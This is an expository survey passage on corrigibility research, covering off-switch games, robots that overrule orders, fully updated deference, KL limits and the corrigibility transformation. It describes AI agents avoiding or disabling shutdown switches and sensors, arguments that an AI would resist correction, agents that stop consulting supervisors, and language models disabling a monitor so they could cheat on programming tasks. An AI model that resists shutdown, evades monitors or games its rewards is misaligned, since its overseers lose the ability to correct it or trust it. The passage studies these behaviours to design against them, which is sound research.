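1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations.
2. For each of those orders, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever heard.
3. If the answer is nearly always yes, it starts to act on its own estimate. Otherwise, it keeps obeying for good.

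A robot with this test earned more for the person than one without it when features were missing, and just as much when none were. The test is sensible and takes little effort, but the robot runs it only once. If the coffee drinker's doctor tells her in the third month to give up caffeine, caffeine starts to matter to her long after the trial has ended, and a robot with no feature for caffeine will treat her new orders as mistakes.

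In later work, robot arms check each correction as it comes. The robot in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) estimates how well its own features explain a person's push on the arm, and learns less from the push when they explain it badly. This significantly reduced unintended learning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tested the idea in an online study, where participants corrected the arm's distance from a table, its distance from a person or the angle of a cup. When the robot lacked the feature that a participant was correcting, its confidence in the correction was close to zero. When it had the feature, its confidence was higher and varied with how well the participant had made the correction.

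This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it also means that the robot learns very little from the person's correction. The robot's confidence may be low because she is careless, in which case it should rely more on what it has already learned about her, or because it lacks a feature that she cares about, in which case it should obey. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves telling these cases apart to future work, which is a serious gap for a robot that must decide whether to overrule someone.

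Researchers disagree about how much small errors in the robot's model of a person matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very slight error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors about what the person wants. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that produce arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions they consider reasonable under which the error about her preferences grows only in proportion to the error about her behaviour. Their result is encouraging for a coffee machine, but a designer with more at stake would need to know that those conditions hold.

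### A faulty learner and the shutdown command

Carey's robot with the sign error, described above, ignores a shutdown command because it overrates the risky action. As Carey explains, the theorem that a robot's disobedience never hurts on average doesn't apply here, because it assumes the robot's beliefs are correct.

Hard-wiring the robot to obey the command solves the problem only if it can't avoid the switch. In one of Carey's later games it can, by taking a detour. The designer tries to remove its reason to do so by crediting it, when it shuts down, with whatever it expected to earn by carrying on. These are the payoffs:

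| What the robot does | Real worth to the person | Worth by the faulty robot's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Starts the risky action and shuts down on command | 0 | 2 or 54 |
| Avoids the switch, if the detour costs it 0.01 | 2 or −50 | 1.99 or 53.99 |
| Avoids the switch, if the detour gains it 0.01 | 2 or −50 | 2.01 or 54.01 |

If the detour has a small drawback, the robot stays within reach of the switch and the person can expect to gain 0.9. If it has a small benefit, the robot avoids the switch, and she can expect a loss whatever orders she gives. Carey thinks the benefit is just as realistic as the drawback, because a robot might find another use for the switch's parts. A large fixed reward for shutting down works no better, since even a robot without the fault would then shut down and be useless.

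Carey also found that a flawed robot can pass the test for missing features. This can happen when the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, records both as the same action, and always performs the bad one when it chooses for itself. For example, a coffee machine might confuse decaf with ordinary coffee. Its owner orders decaf ten times, and the machine records ten orders for "coffee", which match its predictions perfectly. It passes the test and serves her ordinary coffee from then on. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore that command forever without detecting a discrepancy. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module that engineers can verify, not on everything else in the robot being right.

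### Fully updated deference

Carey's robots have bugs, but Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an AI uncertain about its goal would stop deferring even if its code ran exactly as written. He makes this argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment.

He imagines an AI that considers three goals possible and thinks that people know which is right. It starts to pursue one of them and sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button. It infers that this goal is wrong and gives each of the other two a probability of 50 percent. If no single plan serves both remaining goals well, the AI has a reason to let itself be shut down, because people will then pursue the right one. Suppose, with numbers chosen here for illustration, that a compromise between the two goals would score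 40 out of 100, while people left to themselves would score 60. The AI would then prefer shutdown, even though people would achieve what they want only imperfectly.

But the AI could also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it would score 95 that way, it would prefer this to being shut down, which scores 60. Once it has learned all it can, it is no longer uncertain and so no longer has a reason to defer. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. The repeated game can't represent this option, because nothing a robot does in one round affects what it can do in the next.

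Yudkowsky argues that making the AI believe it can never find out which goal is right would also fail. The AI defers to people only if it thinks their behaviour depends on the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If some uncertainty can't be resolved, the AI will eventually average over the goals that could still be right and act as if it had a fixed goal.

None of this would matter much if the AI were certain to arrive at the right goal, but Yudkowsky worries that nobody knows how to write a starting belief and a learning rule that would lead it to that goal. An AI that ends up with the wrong goal would resist correction as firmly as one programmed with that goal from the start.

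### Whether the model can be trusted

The Berkeley researchers have a good defence of disobedience when the robot has learned correctly. Once the coffee machine knows its owner's taste, her unexpected orders are mistakes, and obeying them would give her worse coffee. Under Theorem 2, the benefit of disobeying exactly equals the loss her mistakes would have caused. A person who wants the robot to obey these orders too is asking for worse service, unless being able to overrule it is itself one of the things she wants.

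Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *Should Robots be Obedient?*, debated the point with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell objected that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero. He said an AI with sensible starting beliefs would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He argued that even if it settled on a goal that differed from the true one by 0.1 percent, people would get at least 99.9 percent of what was possible, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

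Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of collecting it, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that with any learning rule people now know how to write, the AI's average guess would still be far from human values at that point. He also maintained that even with a perfect rule, the AI would do what people want without letting them correct it, so if the programmers had left out a line of code, it wouldn't let them put it back.

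Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, declined to say who was right, but thought the disagreement depended on whether an AI could form a wrong model of what people want that no evidence would correct. That seems right, since Yudkowsky doesn't deny that a robot with the correct model should overrule mistakes, and Russell doesn't claim that an AI certain of a bad goal would accept being switched off. The coffee machine that assumes fixed tastes is an intermediate case, since it gives way after 21 orders. If its list of possible tastes leaves out hers, it may never give way.

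The robot's confidence is poor evidence of which situation it is in. After 20 orders for strong coffee and one for weak, a robot that assumes fixed tastes puts the odds that its user still prefers strong at more than a quintillion to one. Given the same orders, a robot that allows a 5 percent chance of change puts the odds at less than two to one. Nearly all of the first robot's extra confidence comes from its untested assumption that tastes are fixed.

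Better methods of tracking uncertainty might narrow the gap. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote both the off-switch and obedience papers, called models of this kind primarily an analytical tool. He didn't claim that building them into the AI systems of the time would meaningfully reduce the risk from very advanced AI, because he thought existing methods couldn't track uncertainty well enough.

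Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that designers make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime. Designers can do this with the trial period, or by having the robot obey in randomly chosen rounds, whose share shrinks towards zero. The robot still gains the full autonomy advantage in the end. Both methods reduce the person's control on a schedule, whether or not anyone has checked what the robot has learned.

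*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) holds that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe, but that it would be irresponsible not to let people have the last word in at least some situations. For the coffee machine, a second key that means "I really do want weak" could be enough. The owner would press it only when the machine had overruled her by mistake, so the machine would still catch most of her slips, and she would get her weak coffee on the first morning instead of the 21st. The key has to work regardless of what the machine has inferred about her, because otherwise it would be one more order for the machine to interpret.

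## Two robots that learn their task under one supervisor

A factory supervisor usually watches several robots, and what one robot should do may depend on what the others are doing. Dable-Heath and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute extended the off-switch game to two robots under one supervisor. In the one-robot game, the robot stopped asking once it was sure enough about a customer who sometimes erred. The hypothesis that a willing robot might learn not to ask comes from the two-robot game.

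Each robot can choose α, choose β, or let the supervisor choose between them. The paper writes this third move as ν in some places and ω in others. The supervisor picks the available option worth most when she is right and the one worth least when she is wrong. The robots move at the same time, so each must consider what the other will probably do. In a Nash equilibrium, neither robot could do better by changing only its own move.

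Dable-Heath and colleagues call the game corrigible if it has a single equilibrium and both robots ask in it. This definition is strict in that a second equilibrium without asking is enough to disqualify the game. But it covers only asking, so robots in a game that meets it could still resist retraining.

### Copper and steel

The paper's example is a pair of industrial robots that don't know which of two resources each should process. Call the resources copper and steel. Under the copper plan, Robot A should process copper and Robot B steel, and under the steel plan it is the other way round. The supervisor knows which plan is in force, and both robots want what she wants:

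| What the robots process | Worth under the copper plan | Worth under the steel plan |
|---|---|---|
| A copper, B steel | 4 | 1 |
| Both copper | 3 | 3 |
| Both steel | 2 | 2 |
| A steel, B copper | 1 | 4 |

The paper writes these games as (3,4,1,2) and (3,1,4,2) and presents its results for them as a coloured diagram. The numbers below follow from its payoff matrices and assume a supervisor who is right 90 percent of the time.

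Suppose Robot A is thinking of processing copper without asking. If the copper plan is in force, asking carries a 10 percent chance of a wrong instruction, which would lose 2 points, so it loses 0.2 on average. If the steel plan is in force, asking brings a 90 percent chance of a correction worth 1 point, so it gains 0.9. Where q is the robot's belief in the copper plan, asking is better as long as

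0.9 × (1 − q) > 0.2 × q

This holds until q reaches about 82 percent. The same calculation for steel shows that Robot A should also ask whenever q is above about 5 percent. Robot B has more to lose under the steel plan, so it should ask when q is between about 18 and 95 percent. Both robots therefore ask when q is between about 18 and 82 percent. Neither robot's limits depend on what the other does, so both asking is the only equilibrium in that range.

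Now the robots learn from the supervisor's answers, starting with a 50 percent belief in the copper plan. Both ask, and she assigns copper to A and steel to B. Her answer is 90 percent reliable, so Bayes' rule raises their belief to 90 percent. That is above Robot A's limit, so in the next round it processes copper without asking. Robot B asks again and hears "steel" again. The belief rises to about 99 percent, so Robot B stops asking too. After that, neither robot hears from her, so without another source of information they can't discover that she was wrong both times.

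A better supervisor doesn't delay this. If she is right 99 percent of the time, both robots ask over a much wider range, from 2 to 98 percent, but one answer takes them to 99 percent. The two effects cancel out, so for any reliability above two thirds and below 100 percent, Robot A stops after one answer and Robot B stops after a second answer that agrees with the first. If the supervisor is right less than two thirds of the time, the robots never both ask.

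### When the robots get in each other's way

The copper and steel example involves no conflict, because under each plan each robot has a best move whatever the other does. Dable-Heath and colleagues also studied robots that are unsure whether their interests conflict. One of the games these robots might be playing is "harmonic", like rock-paper-scissors, where for any pair of moves one robot would rather switch. The equilibrium may then require the robots to choose their moves at random, with fixed probabilities.

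In parts of this game, a robot consults the supervisor less as she becomes more rational. This is clearest when the robots are certain that their interests conflict. The paper's matrices then imply that if the supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, one robot asks her in 70 percent of rounds and the other in 60 percent. If she is right 90 percent of the time, the first robot asks in 90 percent of rounds and the second in 20 percent. Each robot has to randomise in proportions that give the other no reason to change, so how often it asks depends on what asking is worth to the other robot.

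These robots still ask sometimes although they have nothing left to learn about the game, so certainty alone doesn't always end supervision. But the matrices give each robot its own best result whenever the supervisor is right, so if both ask, each gets 4 points, even though every actual outcome of the game gives them 5 points in total. A supervisor who had to choose one real outcome couldn't give both robots their best result, and this finding might no longer hold.

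Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, avoid this by having the person choose among actual joint outcomes. They describe the Turing Institute's results as two simpler special cases. They also show that two robots can each be willing to ask when alone but refuse when together. In their example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their total worth is a weighted average of the two.

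If the other agent has switched itself off, each agent slightly prefers asking the manager (worth 0.49) to launching at once (0.48). But if the other agent launches, an agent expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from asking, because the manager might then run only the other agent's campaign, which the asking agent thinks is bad. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to launch without asking her.

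Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values. The copper and steel example meets this condition, apart from a constant, because a mistake by one robot loses the same amount whatever the other does. The two robots are therefore playing two separate off-switch games. The result can fail if the value departs even slightly from a sum, and few real workplaces will meet the condition exactly.

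Their paper also has a neat rule for a single robot with a normal belief about an action's worth. If the belief has mean μ and variance σ², and the person is noisily rational with error parameter β (unrelated to the move β), the robot does at least as well by asking if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With β = 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the robot asks about actions whose expected worth is between −0.5 and 0.5. If learning halves the standard deviation, this range shrinks to a quarter of its width, from −0.125 to 0.125.

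### A defender and an attacker

In another of the Turing Institute's games, only one agent is supposed to accept supervision. This agent defends a computer network against an attacker and can consult a supervisor who sees the attacker's move and knows the payoffs. The attacker also knows the payoffs, but doesn't know that the defender has a supervisor. The researchers worry that a defender with access to critical infrastructure might disrupt that infrastructure to remove an intruder.

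In their Theorem 1, the defender has an incentive to ask the supervisor when asking has a higher expected payoff than either of its two ordinary moves, given its beliefs about the payoffs and about what the attacker will do. The theorem has three corollaries, and the first two carry over from the single-robot game. If the defender has any real doubt, it asks a perfectly rational supervisor who is on its side. It gains nothing by asking a supervisor who answers at random. It also has no incentive to ask one who always picks the worse move, however uncertain it is.

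For supervisors who are better than random but not perfect, the researchers averaged results over every pair of symmetric two-move games. The more error-prone the supervisor was, the more uncertain the defender had to be before it would ask, and the relationship was nearly linear. The region in which the defender asks has a different shape with three moves. The researchers expect defenders with many moves or many attackers to be less corrigible because they learn less from each answer.

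### What the hypothesis rests on

Dable-Heath and colleagues calculated equilibria for robots with fixed beliefs and found that asking disappears as those beliefs approach certainty in a common-payoff game, provided that the supervisor sometimes errs. They did not run an experiment with robots that learn, but the paper's appendix outlines one. The robots would spread their belief over all possible two-by-two games and update it after each noisy observation of the supervisor. The researchers hypothesize that the robots would converge on a shared game that matches her true preference and then lose their corrigibility, but they leave open whether learning robots would reach the equilibria at all.

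The hypothesis is plausible for copper and steel, where two updates are enough. But that calculation assumes the robots follow Bayes' rule and consider only one round at a time. A robot that looked further ahead might take longer to stop asking, because an answer now also improves its later decisions. Agrawal and colleagues also hold beliefs fixed, and list the effect of updating them as an open question.

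### A cap on belief

As a possible remedy, the appendix suggests regularisation, a penalty or limit on how far learning may move the robots from their initial state. Dable-Heath and colleagues didn't analyse it and suspect that it would depend heavily on the application. Its simplest form in the copper and steel example is a cap on belief. These are the average payoffs per round once the robots lean towards the copper plan:

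| Who asks | If the copper plan is in force | If the steel plan is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Only Robot B | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the designer caps each robot's belief at 80 percent, so that both keep asking. The cap loses them 0.3 points per round if they have learned the right plan and saves them 2.7 if they have learned the wrong one. It therefore breaks even when the chance that they are wrong is 10 percent.

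After two answers, the robots put that chance at about 1.2 percent. They estimate that the cap loses about 0.26 points per round, which is right if their model of the supervisor is correct. To justify the cap, the designer needs a reason to think that mistakes are at least eight times as common as the robots estimate. Such reasons aren't hard to find. For example, the robots treat the supervisor's two answers as independent, but she may have read both from the same outdated schedule. In that case, the second answer adds no information, the true chance of error is still 10 percent, and the cap breaks even.

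A looser cap of 90 percent would let Robot A act without asking but keep Robot B asking. This is sensible because a mistake by Robot B loses more if the steel plan is in force. Compared with no cap, it lowers the score by 0.1 points when the robots are right and raises it by 1.8 when they are wrong, so it improves the average score once the chance of error exceeds about 5 percent. The coffee machine that allowed for a 5 percent chance of a new taste every day had a similar cap built in. Its belief never stayed above about 94 percent from one day to the next, which would be just low enough to keep Robot B asking.

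None of these figures include the supervisor's time. With a tight cap, the robots ask her in every round for as long as they work, and Dable-Heath and colleagues concede that robots that always depend on a person can't reasonably be called autonomous.

### Distance from the starting point in trained models

A neural network has no single belief for a designer to cap, but designers can limit how far its behaviour moves from that of the model they started with. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to take an action than the original was, averaged over the trained model's actions and expressed in nats. A robot that used to ask half the time and now never asks has moved 0.69 nats per decision. It would have moved just as far if it had begun to ask every time, so a limit on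 distance restricts a gain in supervision as much as a loss.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured what a KL penalty gains and loses. They fine-tuned language models, that is, trained them further on a narrow set of examples. One set contained subtly harmful medical advice, which also made a model give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with medicine. The other tasks were harmless:

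| Result after training | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to general questions, after the medical examples | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Correct answers in algebra with the operators' meanings swapped | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Correct answers to questions in Faroese | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| Correct answers in school mathematics, after training by reward | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The penalty removed most of the general harm, but a model trained under it couldn't learn that a plus sign now meant something else. Such a model learned Faroese without difficulty, so the penalty doesn't block every task that is new to a model. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would impede real uses. Most of the scores come from single runs.

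Mixing other examples into the training worked better in their tests. They picked examples of good behaviour to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and added 5 percent of them to the training data. Harmful answers to general questions fell to 1.5 percent after the medical training, and the model still learned the swapped algebra. However, about 11 percent of its answers were incoherent, compared with less than 1 percent for the penalised model. The equivalent for the two robots would be to keep training them on the situations in which they should ask, while leaving them free to change in other ways. That seems more targeted than limiting all change, but the designer must be able to list those situations.

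A model could lose its habit of asking while it learns something else, so research on forgetting is relevant here. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a model's KL distance from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets of its old ones. A curve based on that distance explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71 percent in language models. Models that learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own answers and receives rewards for good ones, stayed closer to the original and forgot less than models that copied example answers. In the small network, the researchers could work out which set of correct answers was closest to what the original would have given, and a network that copied those answers forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement.

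The reinforcement learners in that study stayed close without any limit on distance, because they learned from answers they were already fairly likely to give. The result is therefore weaker support for such a limit than it appears. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty and found that, in most cases, the penalty made little difference to forgetting. Training on the model's own recent answers made much more difference. The tests of forgetting included two sets of safety questions.

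Later results are less consistent. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that greater distance went with more forgetting on one set of training data and often with less on another, although each comparison used only six models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link between distance and forgetting for one training method and none for another. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind a small language model's old abilities, but the model learned the new task more slowly. A designer can reasonably treat a large distance as a warning of forgetting, but these results give little reason to assume that a small distance rules it out.

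It also matters which data the designer uses to measure the distance. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task because a large model has too many old tasks to list. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) instead applied the penalty to samples of the earlier data, which a language model can generate itself. It found that this prevented forgetting better than ordinary training on the same samples.

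### Staying close to an imitation

For language models, the starting point is usually a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping a capable agent close to such a model may not keep it close to the people the model imitates. Suppose a trusted operator never disables an alarm, but a model that has been learning from her behavior for a while still gives this a probability of 1 in 200. An agent that disables the alarm one time in 200 is at zero distance from the model but at infinite distance from the operator, because she never disables it.

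Their main theorem is about an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the operator's behaviour and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express. One explanation is that she will go on behaving as she always has. Another is that she will do so until some simple event that has never happened before, and will then pursue the agent's reward regardless of the consequences. The second explanation's program is only slightly longer, and no past observation counts against it because the event hasn't occurred, so the predictor must give it some weight. If the program is 20 bits longer, that weight is about one millionth of what the ordinary explanation gets.

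Because a KL limit measures logarithms of probability, an agent can permanently adopt a strange behaviour that the predictor gives a one-in-a-million chance while adding only about 14 nats, once, to its KL divergence. More training data hardly helps, because the bound in the theorem doesn't depend directly on how much data the predictor has seen. The extra data matter only because they include some simple events that hadn't happened before, and there are always others that still haven't. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows so slowly that the safe KL limit can scarcely rise.

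They also trained an actual agent, starting from a language model called Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in written conversations, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. It had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the scoring program counted an empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. In 89 percent of comparisons, another language model judged the original model's conversations better than this agent's.

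A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the original model would do once in 22,000 conversations. The agents used much of their budget early to switch to silence, and then needed very little to stay silent. In longer conversations with the same budget, they were silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise designers to watch the total distance over a whole conversation instead of the average per token. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses 0.3 nats per token as its main limit, the point at which helpfulness began to fall consistently in the models it tested. Over 256 tokens, that comes to about 77 nats, nearly four times the larger budget in the silent-teacher experiment.

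Within a fairly tight limit, the trained agent found a simple, unwanted habit that was possible under its starting model. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal predictor, and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

They propose starting instead from an imitator that asks for help. It keeps several plausible models of the operator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model assigns a 60 percent probability to her choosing copper and 40 percent to steel, and another assigns 30 and 70. The imitator chooses copper 30 percent of the time and steel 40 percent, and asks her the remaining 30 percent. As long as one of its models is correct, the imitator is never more likely than she is to take a given action, so an agent that stays close to the imitator's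 behavior also stays close to hers.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues think that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. In theory, the imitator would also ask for help less as it learned, because its models would come to agree. But it would ask again in a situation where they disagreed. Robots A and B have only their 99 percent belief in the copper plan, which an unfamiliar situation does not lower.

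## Goals built to accept correction whatever has been learned

Most of the robots described so far accept correction only while they are unsure what people want. Some researchers have therefore tried to build acceptance of correction into the goal, so that a system could know its user perfectly and still let people stop or change it.

### Compensation for being stopped

The oldest of these designs is utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues examined in 2015. The agent has one utility function for ordinary work and another for shutting down, and a switch determines which it follows. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that the agent is supposed to keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself, and to have no incentive to prevent people from pressing it or to make them press it. The designer tries to achieve this with the compensation used in Carey's example of the robot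 with the sign error, which credits a stopped agent with the utility it expected from continuing.

The compensation is updated as the system learns, so that it always matches the reward the system expects. A coffee machine that expects 5 points from serving strong coffee gets 5 if its owner stops it. After two presses of the "strong" key, it expects 9.4 points and gets 9.4 if stopped, so it never loses expected points by being stopped.

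The machine also has nothing to gain from keeping its stop key working. If the wire to the key comes loose, the machine has no reason to fix it or tell its owner, although Soares and his colleagues wanted corrigible systems to do one or the other. Even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch can lead the machine to avoid it, as happened with Carey's robot. Soares and his colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements.

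### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts updates. An update can be a new goal or a shutdown, and it arrives through channels the developer has designated.

Suppose a robot carries coffee from the kitchen to its owner, and a delivery is worth 10 points. On the way it passes a sensor through which she can tell it to stop, and she does so on half of its trips. The robot can go directly or first make a detour to disable the sensor, which delays the coffee and loses a point. The transformation has five steps:

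1. The designer lets the robot refuse updates without any penalty. If it had to obey, going directly would be worth 5 points and disabling the sensor first would be worth 9, so it would disable the sensor. When refusing is free, the detour loses a point for nothing.
2. For each route, the robot predicts what it would earn under its original goal if it refused any update. That is 10 points for going directly and 9 for the detour.
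3. This prediction becomes the robot's reward for taking the route, whether it refuses updates or accepts them.
4. The designer adds a small bonus for accepting, here 0.5 points.
5. The robot considers only the reward for its present choice, and receives it after choosing but before acting. It therefore gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

| Robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
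|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, stop if told to | 5 | 10.5 |
| Disable the sensor, refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the sensor, stop if told to | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the transformed goal, the robot does best by going directly and stopping if its owner tells it to. Stopping doesn't reduce its reward, because it received its 10.5 points before it left the kitchen.

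If the robot then learns exactly how she likes her coffee, and a direct delivery becomes worth 20 points, refusing is worth 20 and accepting is worth 20.5. The gap is still 0.5 because what the robot has learned adds equally to both values. The designer chose this gap, and it stays the same even if the robot has learned something wrong. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the advantage of asking shrank as the robot became surer of what its customer wanted.

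Simpler remedies fail in this example. If the designer forbids the robot from refusing, it disables the sensor. A large reward for stopping gives it a reason to walk back and forth past the sensor until its owner stops it.

### What happens to performance

Hudson proves that the robot does as well as before, measured by its original goal, until the first update request arrives. It may do better, because it no longer spends effort avoiding updates. No other goal that meets Hudson's definition of corrigible would do better by that measure. The robot also lets people interrupt it mid-action, and it has no incentive to tamper with its own reward, because tampering would take effect only after it had received the reward.

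The proof requires that the original goal not count its own survival as valuable in itself, and that the same action lead to the same results whichever goal the robot has. The second condition would fail if people treated an obedient robot differently. Hudson expects that they would cooperate with it more, in which case the robot would do better than the theorem guarantees.

A more worrying condition is that every other way of blocking updates must lose the robot points. If disabling the sensor opened a shortcut that gained the robot 1.1 points more than the detour loses, the detour would score higher than going directly. The robot would then disable the sensor, and although it would still obey any command it received, commands could no longer reach it. Hudson recommends building the update channels so that disrupting them always carries at least a small penalty, and acknowledges that an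 AI could still block its own shutdown as a side effect of something else. The condition probably becomes harder to guarantee as a system adapts, because a robot that has learned a house well can find more shortcuts.

The robot also plans as though nobody will ever stop it. Only its original goal can therefore give it a reason to carry a cup of hot coffee in a way that makes stopping halfway safe, or to repair a broken sensor. Carey and Everitt ask that a corrigible agent keep people well enough informed to know when to stop it, and that stopping it does no harm. Hudson leaves both requirements to the original goal, so the designer has to get those parts of the goal right in advance.

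Real systems would have to learn the predictions from experience. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing have the same result, so the agent can learn about both by choosing either. To learn what happens when it refuses a real update, it may have to refuse some during training. Hudson suggests allowing refusals less often as training goes on, which means the supervisor gives up some control early, when mistakes are probably most common.

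### Tests on grids and language models

Hudson tested the idea with simulated agents that crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 32 points. Each had to pass two tiles, and each tile had a 90 percent chance of shutting it down unless the agent first pushed a button to disable the tile. Only one tile was a designated channel, and agents could normally refuse its requests. The intended behaviour was to disable the other tile but accept shutdown from the designated one. These are the results of 64 training runs for each kind of agent, with both tiles active at the start:

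| Agent | Accepted designated shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 3% |
| Original goal | 6% | 11% |
| Original goal plus 128 points for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| Original goal, unable to refuse | 0% | 63% |

The transformed agents accepted shutdown about as often as the 90 percent chance allowed, and they always reached the goal when both tiles were off. Most of the agents that couldn't refuse learned to sabotage the designated tile, as the coffee-robot arithmetic predicts.

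The agents with the 128-point reward are harder to interpret. They could earn four times as much by shutting down as by reaching the goal, yet they hardly ever shut down. All the agents had first practised 512 rounds in which they refused shutdown, and these agents evidently hadn't unlearned it. The transformed goal gives a bonus for every move on which an agent is willing to accept shutdown, while the 128 points came only with an actual shutdown. The transformation may therefore work partly because it gives an agent more frequent feedback.

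In a second simulation, agents earned points for picking ripe and unripe fruit. Picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make them avoid unripe fruit from then on. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 95 to 98 percent of trials, compared with about 5 percent for ordinary agents. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to leave the supervised fruit alone. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked 0.3 pieces of supervised fruit per trial, while ordinary agents picked 7.8.

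Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, while a second model monitored their reasoning and could have them stopped. When the models knew that they could turn the monitor off, they did so in 73 percent of cases on average. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1 percent. But Hudson stated the transformed goal in words, telling the models to behave as if they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The experiment shows that the models followed this instruction, but it's weak evidence about models whose goals come from training. Hudson lists training with the transformed goal as future work.

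### Safety objectives in order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach and gives an assistant five separate objectives:

1. Deference: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Access to the switch: leave the off switch working as well as it would if the assistant did nothing.
3. Truthfulness: make only true statements.
4. Caution: avoid changing what could still be achieved afterwards, measured on a range of other aims.
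5. The task: be useful.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights so far apart that no success at the task can make up for a breach of the objectives above it. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the weights from top to bottom are 200, 150, 100, 80 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 200 on deference and acting without it scores −200, so acting alone loses 400 points and can gain at most 20 on the task. A coffee machine with these weights asks its owner first, whether it knows nothing about her or is 99.9 percent sure what she wants.

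The drawback is that the machine asks her a question every morning. In the original coffee example, after seeing two key presses, the machine estimates that this loses her 0.4 points a day. What it has learned is still of some use, because it can suggest the right cup. Hudson's robot acts without asking and stops if told to, so its owner is spared the questions but has to notice problems herself.

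Nayebi proves that an assistant can be corrigible and harmful on average, or beneficial and incorrigible. To show that this particular assistant benefits people, Nayebi assumes that the person always stops it when, given what she knows, its plan is worse than shutting down. The customer who errs 5 percent of the time doesn't meet that assumption, and the assistant would keep asking her even when her mistakes do more harm than her corrections prevent.

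### How much learning error the guarantee tolerates

With exact objectives and perfect planning, the assistant in a single round always waits, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. In practice it would have to learn at least some of the objectives from data. Nayebi's Theorem 2 limits the probability of failure in that case:

probability of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

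Here C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are wider. For the weights above, and if the smallest penalty for an irreversible step is half the maximum, C is 0.07. If the learned score is off by up to 1 point and planning is perfect, the limit is 28 percent. If the score is off by 3.6 points, about 0.4 percent of its possible range of −540 to 310, the limit exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. The actual failure rate could be far below the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

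Nayebi's abstract mentions mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem limits the largest error across all possible situations. A trained network may be accurate on average but badly wrong in a situation unlike its training data. Wider gaps between the weights don't necessarily help, because a larger weight also magnifies any error in the objective it applies to.

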